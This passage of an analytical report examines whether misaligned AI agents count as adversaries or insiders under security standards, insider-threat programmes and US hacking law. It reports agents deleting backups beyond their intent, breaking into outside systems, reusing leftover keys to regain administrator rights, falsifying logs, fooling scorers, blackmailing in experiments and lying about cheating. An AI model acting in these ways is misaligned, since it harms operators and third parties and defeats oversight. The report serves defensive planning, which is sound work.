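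Duplicate systems also give less protection against an agent. If two backup stores each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, both will fail in about one year in 10,000. But an agent that needs storage space has the same reason to empty both, so the two losses would not be independent.

The guide also lets planners drop an attack from their list if they haven't identified an adversary capable of it. One entry describes malicious software already inside the organisation that scans for targets. Because the scanning never crosses the network's outer boundary, detection systems outside that boundary will miss it. A misaligned agent on an internal server could scan in the same way, but a company that has listed no capable adversary inside its network may already have dropped the entry.

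Organisations can avoid this now, because NIST invites them to adapt the guide's categories. The guide's scales for rating adversaries don't mention malice or consciousness. An assessor could reasonably rate the Hugging Face attackers high on capability, since they carried out many coordinated attacks, and low or moderate on intent, since they wanted particular data and showed no interest in disrupting the business. Those ratings would be rough but more useful than a count of affected servers.

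Habits of language may be harder to change than the forms. The Frontier Model Forum names misaligned actions as a chief concern in agent security, yet describes their results as "accidental harms to users". The word "accidental" is fair if it means that nobody wanted the harm, but misleading if it suggests that the agent caused it by mistake.

### Texts written for AI

Most standards written specifically for AI do not close the gap, because they treat the AI system as something to protect from attackers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is unlikely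 to include an operator's own agent, since the agent is the system being protected.

A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. An agent that oversteps would most naturally fall under that paragraph. The Act therefore separates outsiders from faults, much as SP 800-30 does. The article's cybersecurity paragraph also mentions "model flaws", which a regulator could perhaps stretch to cover misalignment. In case 3, Article 15 could apply to the victim's system, but only if it is a high-risk AI system.

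NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and its treatment of agents concentrates on outsiders who hijack them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, is built around adversaries too. One of its entries covers self-replicating prompts, which a model spreads from session to session. In that entry, somebody first plants the prompt, so the model is a hijacked intermediary.

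The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems. The threats it covers are mostly familiar attacks on AI, such as data poisoning and attempts to extract information about training data. But it also requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. That requirement applies regardless of who the attacker is, or whether there is one. It would have limited what the maintenance agent could delete, whether or not the agent counted as an adversary.

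OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications goes furthest toward treating the agent itself as the attacker. It has an entry for rogue agents, defined as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. A prompt injection may start the departure, but the entry focuses on the harmful behaviour that follows, and its examples include agents that nobody hijacked. In one example, which closely resembles the maintenance case, agents told to reduce cloud costs learn that they can do so by deleting backups.

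The entry covers cases 1, 2 and 3 because it refers to an agent's intended function as well as its authorised scope. It fits case 4 less well, because a shopping assistant that buys what its customer asked for hasn't departed from its function, even if the shop objects. OWASP's word "malicious" is also a poor choice, since an agent that deletes backups to save money needn't be malicious in the ordinary sense. The list is advice from a voluntary organisation, so a company can ignore it and still follow every binding rule that applies to it.

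### NIST's work on agent security

NIST took a similar step in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information about the security of AI agents. The request separated three kinds of risk. The first comes from hostile data that an agent reads while working, as in prompt injection. The second comes from insecure models, such as those trained on poisoned data. The third is that an uncompromised model may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without any adversarial input. NIST's examples of this were specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

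Information security exists to protect those three properties, so NIST was treating misalignment as a security problem and not just a matter of product quality. However, a request for information creates no new duties and doesn't change the definitions in the glossary.

In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. In the paper, the center asked how organisations should identify agents, limit what they may do, record their actions and guard against prompt injection. NIST makes recommendations in the same area in its post on agents' credentials, discussed earlier. These measures help against any agent, including a misaligned one. But they deal mainly with agents' identity and access, whereas the third kind of risk includes harm done by a correctly identified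 agent using only the access it was given.

### Two lists of adversaries

Researchers who write threat models for agents could go further than the standards bodies, since they don't have to preserve old definitions. Two papers from 2026 show how much these researchers still tend to look for a human attacker.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists five classes of adversary: outside attackers with no special access, people who plant hostile content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and developers, and outside services that an attacker has taken over. It doesn't list the model. The survey includes the model's weights and standing instructions in the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system.

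The survey calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and recommends checking its output before anything runs. But it always attributes bad output to bad input that somebody supplied. In one example, an attacker hides a command in a software project's documentation, and a coding assistant reads it and runs it. The survey traces such attacks on a graph in which an attacker's content leads to a model's bad decision and then to damage, so the graph has no first step for an incident that begins with the model's own decision.

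The survey proposes two metrics, an Unsafe Action Rate and an Out-of-Role Action Rate, that apply more broadly than its list. Both measure the agent's conduct, so an organisation could use them on an agent that nobody has attacked.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a system that checks an agent's actions against company policy before they happen. Its list of adversaries is slightly wider. It includes hostile users, hostile content, compromised tools, human insiders and "malicious agents", which may be compromised, misconfigured or acting on authority that someone has manipulated. A misconfigured agent can therefore count as an adversary even when no outsider is involved. But an agent that is correctly configured and still pursues its task by unacceptable means doesn't match the description, and Tallam places model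 alignment outside the paper's scope.

The exclusion matters less than it appears, because several of Tallam's threats don't require an adversary. In one, an agent reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company. Each step is permitted, but together they leak the document. In another, an agent makes a series of permitted changes that turn a business process into one nobody approved. A checker that looks at the whole plan could stop either, whether the cause was an injection or the model's own choice. Tallam says the system blocks a forbidden action regardless of why the model proposed it.

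It can do so only if someone has forbidden the action. If the company's policy doesn't mention backups, the checker has no rule to apply to the maintenance agent. Apart from some limits on network traffic, Tallam also excludes attacks that exhaust a system's resources, which is roughly how OpenAI's agents brought down Artifactory. The evidence so far comes from tests of the policy engine, not from a trial of the full system against a live agent.

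Both papers propose defences that would restrain a misaligned agent, but neither includes one in its list of adversaries. The omission is understandable in a paper with limited scope. It becomes a problem when a company copies the list into its own threat model and assumes the list is complete.

### Are the existing controls enough?

One response is that the definitions don't matter much, because security controls apply to any process. If an account isn't allowed to delete files, the computer will block the deletion whether a person or an AI agent is using the account. NIST's guide defines authentication as verifying the identity of a "user, process, or device", so the definition isn't limited to humans. In 2025 the agency also began drafting supplements that adapt SP 800-53, its main catalogue of controls, to AI systems, including agents, which would make little sense if the catalogue needed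 replacing.

The Frontier Model Forum at first takes the opposite view, arguing that agents pose security challenges that "existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed to address". The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict. Common identity management standards assume that an application behaves predictably and acts for a single user or machine, whereas an agent may pass work to other agents. Monitoring designed for actions that humans start may also miss problems in long tasks shared among many agents.

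The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the Frontier Model Forum accepts that SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar frameworks remain relevant for infrastructure, and says conventional controls suit the environment in which an agent runs. The existing controls therefore work well for cases 2 and 3, where an agent has to get past a barrier. Many of the weaknesses in the July intrusion were ordinary security weaknesses, such as a single credential shared among many agents.

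But people have to choose the controls and act on the alerts. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test run after the Artifactory alert, and they might have decided differently if the same activity had come from an unknown person. This is only a plausible reading, because OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the staff regarded the agents as a fault. Still, a threat model that omits agents would encourage that kind of mistake.

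The argument from existing controls is weakest in Case 1. The maintenance agent had permission to delete the backups, so the controls worked as configured and allowed the deletion. Tighter permissions would have helped, and so would following the Frontier Model Forum's advice to require human confirmation before an irreversible action. Both ideas are old, but an organisation has a reason to apply them to a trusted agent only if it expects that agent to misuse its legitimate access, and most of the definitions above give it no such reason.

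The table applies the main definitions to the four cases. "Depends" in case 4 means the answer depends on whether the site owner's refusal overrides the user's permission.

| Definition | What it turns on | Case 1: within permission, against intent | Case 2: beyond permission, operator's systems | Case 3: third party's system | Case 4: user agrees, site owner objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, attack as "malicious activity" | Malice | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
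| NIST, attack in the industrial guide | Lack of authorisation, or an attempt to compromise the system | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| NIST, attack in the active content guide | Damage alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it does damage |
| ISO/IEC 27000, attack (from SNIA) | Destruction or similar harm, or lack of authorisation | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| NIST, adversary, main definition | Being a person or a human organisation | No | No | No | No |
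| NIST, adversary in the hash function guide | Lack of authorisation, or defeating protections | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| NIST, threat source in SP 800-30 | Which of four types fits | Poor fit, nearest is structural | Poor fit, nearest is structural | Poor fit, nearest is structural | Poor fit |
| Common Criteria, threat agent | The owner's interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, attack by a third party | An outsider tampering with a high-risk AI system | No | No | Only if the target is such a system | No |
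| OWASP, rogue agent | Departure from intended function or authorised scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| NIST's January 2026 request, risk without adversarial input | A threat to security from an uncompromised model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it threatens security |

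## Deciding whether to treat the agent as an insider

Existing controls helped least at the company whose maintenance agent deleted its backups, because the agent used only access that somebody had given it. Many organisations already have an insider-risk programme for this kind of problem. It sets out in advance who may do what and who checks, on the assumption that some people with legitimate access will eventually misuse it, out of malice or carelessness. If an agent counts as an insider, the company can extend that programme instead of creating a new one.

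### What makes someone an insider

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which guides US federal agencies' programmes, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to an organisation's resources, such as its staff, buildings, information or networks. It defines the insider threat as the risk that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the organisation. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a CISA page, quotes both definitions. NIST's *insider threat* entry reproduces a national security version that covers only harm to the security of the United States.

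CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, so an engineer who left last year still counts. The CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University refers to an individual who has or had authorised access and might use it, "maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that harms the organisation. New Jersey's cybersecurity agency, NJCCIC, uses similar wording in *Insider Threats* (2022).

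All of these require authorised access and possible harm, and none requires malice. CISA does, however, sort insiders by state of mind. An intentional insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance, an accidental insider makes a mistake such as mistyping an email address, and a negligent insider knows the policy and ignores it. The maintenance agent doesn't fit any of these categories well. It deleted the backups on purpose, but it had no grievance and nobody had given it a policy on backups to ignore. The agents that wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and carried on anyway come closer to negligence, although their conduct was more serious than that term suggests.

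The bigger obstacle is the word "person". Apollo Research found that most US frameworks refer to "a person" or define insiders as "personnel". The US Department of Commerce, for instance, defines an insider as a person within a group or organisation.

Private companies can write their own definitions, and many have included agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports on a survey by Trellix, a security vendor, in which 78% of 600 chief information security officers said their definition of insider risk includes AI agents and machine identities (accounts that belong to software). At the 587 companies that had an insider incident, respondents attributed an average of 28% of incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 43% to carelessness by staff and other trusted users, and 29% to deliberate abuse by the same group. The 28% is a rough guide at best, because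 Trellix sells products for this problem and "autonomous systems" could cover a lot of ordinary automation.

Whether an agent is an insider depends on whose systems it is using. OpenAI's agents were insiders at OpenAI, where they had a credential for the package store, but intruders at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to let them in. The label therefore suits case 1 and usually case 2, where an agent starts with some access to its operator's systems and exceeds it. It doesn't suit case 3. In case 4, Amazon probably wouldn't call Comet an insider, because it doesn't want Comet on its site at all.

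### Do insider programmes leave agents out?

In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the case for treating agents as insiders in a memorandum with the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The argument begins with the access AI has at the US Department of War. The department now runs AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on GenAI.mil can work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

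The memorandum then describes harmful behaviour in research settings, where models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, reported their operators to outsiders and tried to copy their own weights. Each corresponds to something security officers already handle. A model that sent classified files to a journalist, for example, would have caused a leak. The memorandum concedes that behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in use. But it also counts mistakes, such as an accidental disclosure, and the definitions cover those too, so the argument depends less on the laboratory results than it first appears to.

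The memorandum concludes from access and harm together that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Programmes written for people may still miss it. The memorandum adds that the risk from AI could even be higher than the risk from staff, because only staff are covered by a working programme. This comparison is about missing safeguards, not about whether an agent is more likely than an employee to do damage.

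Events since June partly support the claim of a gap. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) warns that organisations relying on the guide to cover agents will have a blind spot. Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that insiders now include AI agents working inside a company, though his company sells software for managing the identities of such agents.

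US agencies have addressed rogue AI agents separately from insider threats. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices in October for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents involving these agents. An organisation could adopt them without changing its insider programme.

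The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is a year older than the memorandum and names models as an insider threat. Companies that sign it commit to guarding against insider threats, which expressly include sabotage and self-exfiltration by AI models. Self-exfiltration here means that a model accesses its own weights in secure storage or transfers them out. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code, includes a related measure that requires signatories to specify the threat actors they are defending against, including insider threats. Read together, these provisions require a signatory to plan for its own model as an insider.

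The measures listed under that heading still deal largely with people. Two are background checks and staff training. The other two are isolating the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and checking training data for tampering. Signatories are supposed to test their insider defences through "periodic personnel integrity testing". They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, so they are free to test their models as well.

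The code also has a narrow reach. It is voluntary and applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the people who led the drafting assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies. Its insider provisions mainly protect model weights and training. A company that only runs a maintenance agent and a US government department that uses somebody else's model both fall outside it. The code therefore doesn't refute the memorandum, which is about US government programmes, but it does show that the drafting problem is small, since the EU solved it in one clause.

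### How closely an agent resembles an employee

"Functionally indistinguishable" is a fair description of the damage, since a deleted backup is gone and a leaked file is public whether an administrator or an agent was responsible. But the memorandum's conclusion goes too far when it extends the phrase from the risk to the models themselves, calling them functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. Insider programmes rely on facts about people that don't hold for software.

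The largest difference from a human insider is that a company can run many copies of the same agent. Most of 700 employees would refuse to join a break-in because people differ in character, but 700 copies of a model have much the same tendencies. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and it found only one that refused because the activity was malicious. Copies don't all act alike (Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs in AISI's test), but a weakness in one is probably present in the rest.

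Agents also work faster than the people who investigate them. Pogorelec reports that Trellix's respondents said they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions over five days in July. At that rate, agents would carry out about 2,200 actions in those 15 hours.

Finally, an agent has no career, no wages and no fear of prison. CISA notes that many malicious insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a small bonus or a dismissal, and managers learn to look for those grievances. The company's maintenance agent was trying to finish a routine job by six o'clock, so the company would have had no comparable warning.

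Some differences between an agent and an employee help the defender. A company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it any access, record every command, and stop it without a disciplinary hearing. Investigators can also replay an incident with one fact changed, as Anthropic and AISI did, which they could not do with an employee.

### What experiments show about agents misusing access

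The best-known evidence for the insider comparison is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which the Apollo memorandum cites. Researchers put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read and send email. In the main scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

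When the researchers varied the pressure on the agent, they found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could lead to harmful behaviour without the other. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

These percentages don't measure how often deployed agents blackmail people. The researchers built the scenario to leave few good options, and they put the affair in a short set of emails where any reader would notice it. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Models may also have treated the scenario as fiction, though one result makes that a poor explanation for the blackmail. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. However, later incidents showed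 that a model's stated belief about its situation is weak evidence.

The study set out to show that a model can turn legitimate access against its operator without an outsider prompting it, and it did. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models no longer blackmail in this evaluation. Better training could explain that, but the scenario has been public since June 2025, and newer models may recognise it. A model that doesn't blackmail in this evaluation could also still use other kinds of coercion, such as the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created in AISI's test.

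The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

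One of Gray Swan's examples closely resembles the maintenance case. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
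| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst of the 20 tested.

The spread between models is the most useful result. A security officer choosing between two of these models could change the cheating rate in these scenarios by a factor of more than 70, which is probably a bigger effect than most controls would have. Small differences near the top deserve less weight because each variant ran only a few times.

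Even the lowest rate adds up. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

Real work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the true figure could be much lower, though it could be higher in a company whose systems are unusually easy to game. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them, but this makes it hard for buyers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

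It is also unclear how much cheating on small tasks reveals about serious sabotage. Cawley (2026) asserts a connection in the title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An August study by Anthropic, mentioned by InternetUA, gives this some support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But an agent that deletes a colleague's file to save space is taking a shortcut, and the rate of shortcuts doesn't measure how often an agent would leak secrets, so a company worried about leaks should test for them separately.

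### Planning for a hostile agent without finding one

Researchers in the field of AI control design safeguards as if the model were working against its operator. This is a planning assumption, and it can be sensible even for an agent that is almost certainly harmless.

Suppose a company puts the chance that its agent will destroy something worth $2 million at 1 in 200 per year, and a safeguard would prevent 80% of such losses. The expected saving is

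$$0.005 \times 0.8 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$8{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

The safeguard is worth buying at any price below that, even though the company believes there is a 99.5% chance nothing will happen. Banks reason the same way when they require two signatures on large payments without having concluded that the first signatory is a thief.

A finding that a model is hostile needs evidence of what that model was trying to do, drawn from records and replays. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support that finding for the models involved in the main incidents. A company can still plan as if its agent were an adversary, because the damage would have been the same if those models had been hostile.

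A company can plan for an agent being hostile without having proof that it is. If the company waits for proof before restricting the agent, the proof will probably come from an incident. But if it treats its own threat model as proof, it may assume every deletion is sabotage and stop looking for other causes, such as a planted instruction or a clean-up job with the wrong date.

Governments have so far made a milder assumption. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts published guidance telling organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency (quoted in the newsletter of TinyFish, a software vendor). That assumption justifies keeping backups where the maintenance agent can't reach them, but it gives less reason to prepare for an agent that keeps looking for a way around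 a safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did when they lost their message board.

Experts seem to regard acting on the stronger assumption as cost-effective but not yet urgent. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure fifth among security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but didn't place it in their top ten for importance. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for companies that sell related services.

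### Which insider measures carry over

Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires, applies to agents almost unchanged. The computer enforces the limit regardless of who holds the account or why they want more access. CyberScoop reports that the May guidance recommends a verified identity for each agent and credentials that expire quickly. Expiry is especially useful for agents because it ends access they no longer need, as collecting keys does when an employee leaves. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator rights on July 19 with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Least privilege can't prevent every misuse, though, since an agent that maintains backups may need permission to delete some of them.

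Separation of duties works for AI agents only if the approver is independent of the agent proposing the action. Among people, it prevents any one person from completing a dangerous action, so a dishonest employee has to recruit a colleague and risk exposure. Two copies of the same model offer much less protection, because whatever leads one to propose a bad deletion may lead the other to approve it. METR ran into a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the Hugging Face transcripts. A different model is a better approver, and a human is better still for irreversible actions. According to CyberScoop, the guidance requires human approval for high-impact actions and has the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions qualify.

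Monitoring works better on agents than on people in some respects. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other. An agent has no privacy of its own to protect, although its logs may contain other people's messages. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived somebody. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion is less reassuring given the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents falsified entries in some transcripts.

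Speed is the harder problem, because a weekly review of unusual activity may catch an employee who copies files over several months, but an agent could copy the same files in minutes. Monitoring therefore has to be able to pause an agent automatically, at least before an irreversible step. Apollo Research recommends continuous monitoring that reports misaligned actions and blocks them promptly. Staff also have to take the alerts seriously, and OpenAI's on-call staff didn't do so in June.

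Vetting has to change more, because an agent has no criminal record, debts or former employers for a background check to examine. Testing before deployment takes the place of that check. The memorandum recommends adversarial tests in the setting where the agent will work, and public results such as Gray Swan's can serve as a rough equivalent of a job reference. But a clean result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so if the developer replaces the model, the company should test again, as it would vet a new hire.

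Interviewing the agent is also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes a separate AISI study of five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five took banned shortcuts, and when researchers asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models admitted it less than half the time. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. A company that wants to know what its agent did should read the logs before asking the agent.

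An organisation can first ask whether it needs an agent at all, a question that rarely comes up when vetting staff. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, because these may carry less risk than an agent. For example, a script with a fixed list of files would not have deleted another repository's backups.

Of the controls used against insiders, deterrence works least well on agents. Employees tempted to steal data may hold back because they could lose their job or go to prison. No one can fine or imprison an agent, and threatening to replace it could make matters worse, since the threat of replacement was one of the pressures that led to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. Expecting a check doesn't necessarily make an agent behave, either. OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to check their methods and, by METR's account,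 set out to fool it. Developers can train a model to avoid certain conduct, but an operator can't do that with the kind of written warning it gives staff.

Deterrence still works on the people around the agent. An administrator who opened all 40 repositories to it because that was quicker might have taken more care knowing that someone would review the decision.

### Does the label attribute motives to software?

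One objection to calling an agent an insider is that the word suggests disloyalty. People associate it with spies and embezzlers, and software can't betray anyone. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a security vendor, told SecureWorld that badly governed agents can act "beyond their intended scope" without any human intent. On that view, calling the agent an insider makes bad engineering sound like treachery.

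CISA's scheme counts an employee who leaves a laptop on a train as an insider threat, even if the employee meant no harm. An insider-threat programme can likewise cover an agent because of its access and the harm it could do.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a similar position in October 2026. The Next Web reported that he wanted companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who could make a mistake or come under an attacker's influence, and to make sure that an authorised person could stop it partway through a task. Neither risk requires malicious intent on the model's part. Microsoft sells AI agents and the security tools to manage them, so the advice also suits its business.

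The objection is still partly right about blame. Describing the maintenance agent as a rogue insider in a report draws attention away from the administrator who gave it access to 40 repositories and the manager who let the storage fill up. Security chiefs already seem uneasy about being blamed, since 69% of those in the Trellix survey worried about their own liability. An organisation can reduce the problem if, for each agent in its insider programme, it names a human owner and the person who approved the agent's access.

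## Testing access and authorisation under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking in the United States, is the US statute most likely to apply when an AI agent accesses a computer it shouldn't. Congress passed it in the 1980s with human intruders in mind, and in 1996 extended it to any "protected computer". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that this term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. That covers almost anything connected to the internet.

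Victims can sue under the CFAA, and courts apply the same wording in civil and criminal cases. A ruling in a lawsuit between two companies therefore also affects what counts as a crime.

### The elements of the access offence

The CFAA is section 1030 of the US Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. It contains several offences, and the one at the centre of most disputes is § 1030(a)(2)(C). A prosecutor has to prove five things:

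1. *Whoever.* A person did it. Companies count as persons.
2. *Intentionally.* That person meant to get in and didn't end up there by accident.
3. *Accesses.* The person entered a computer system or a part of one.
4. *Without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access.* The person had no right to enter the system, or had a right to enter but took information from a part that was off limits.
5. *Obtains information.* The person got information from a protected computer. Reading it is generally enough.

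A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out.

Until recently, people argued about authorisation and hardly ever about the first and third elements, because it was obvious who had entered the computer.

### Gates up or down

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the fourth element. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database. He had a valid login and was entitled to run searches, but his department's policy forbade searches for private reasons. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding his authorised access, and a jury convicted him.

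The Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Someone who misuses information they were entitled to get doesn't commit this offence, however bad their motive. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same applies to each area inside it. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court, explains that "without authorization" is aimed at outside hackers, who face a closed gate at the entrance, and "exceeds authorized access" at people who are allowed in but go through a closed gate further inside.

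The Court worried that if breaking an employer's computer policy were enough to violate the Act, ordinary employees who read the news on a work laptop could be federal criminals.

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be technological, such as a password, or can also be a contract or policy. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote baffling, because the only restriction on Van Buren was a policy and he won. EFF, a digital rights group, reads the footnote narrowly and doubts that clever drafting can easily turn terms of service into a gate. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, suggests that written limits might bind insiders, who agree to them when they take a job, but not outsiders, who never agreed to them.

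The Project DISCO reading would matter most for companies that run agents internally, but later case law counts against it. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), a dispute between a company and its employees, the Third Circuit appeals court declined to extend the CFAA to breaches of computer-use policies. The court noted that employers can sue for breach of contract, fraud or negligence instead.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data isn't access "without authorization". hiQ had collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn, which was blocking about 95 million automated collection attempts a day, objected. An agent that reads a public web page is therefore not hacking, even if the site's owner objects. But hiQ still lost on other grounds. According to the law firm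 Ropes & Gray, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

### An agent on its operator's own systems

The easiest way to test case 1 is to put a human in the agent's place. Suppose an employee with the maintenance agent's access had deleted the other teams' backups to make room. The company would have good reason to fire this person. But the employee had access to the backup store, and the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises the ruling as holding that someone who has access for specific purposes doesn't break the CFAA by using it for others. The employee also obtained no information, since deleting a file isn't reading it.

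So case 1 is usually not unauthorised access when a human does it, and using software instead can't make it so. Footnote 8 leaves room for an exception. If an administrator had opened a folder by mistake and the company had told the employee in writing to stay out, a court might treat the written order as a gate, though *Van Buren* and *Durenleau* both make that unlikely.

In case 2, access is not permitted. An employee who obtains administrator rights without permission and reads restricted files has exceeded authorised access, and the law still covers this kind of conduct after *Van Buren*. When an agent does the same on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did in the company's package store, it is hard to identify a person who has committed the offence. The agent and the computer both belong to the company, and a company can't enter its own computer without authorisation because it grants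 that authorisation itself.

The answer changes if a person was directing the agent. An engineer who tells an agent to break into the payroll system has used a tool to exceed their own access. An outsider who uses prompt injection to make the company's own agent break in has entered without authorisation, which is a fairly ordinary hacking case despite the unusual tool.

### The damage offence

A separate CFAA offence, § 1030(a)(5)(A), fits the maintenance case better. It applies to a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command and, by doing so, intentionally causes damage without authorisation. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deleting a backup counts.

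This offence requires the damage to be unauthorised, but it doesn't require access of any kind. Someone authorised to access the backup store can therefore still commit it by intentionally destroying the contents without permission. Two related offences cover causing damage recklessly and causing damage and loss even without recklessness, but both also require unauthorised access. Of the three, an insider with valid access can commit only the one that requires intentional damage.

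Courts have applied the Act to insiders. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted files and disabled backups just before resigning. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, so he couldn't have acted without authorisation. The court disagreed because his permission to delete files for work didn't extend to sabotaging his employer.

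The employee who deleted other teams' backups could face similar liability. The employee knowingly sent the commands and intended to delete the files, and write access to the store does not clearly include permission to empty it. The defence would be that the employee honestly believed deleting old backups was allowed. Thomas had no such defence because he intended to do harm.

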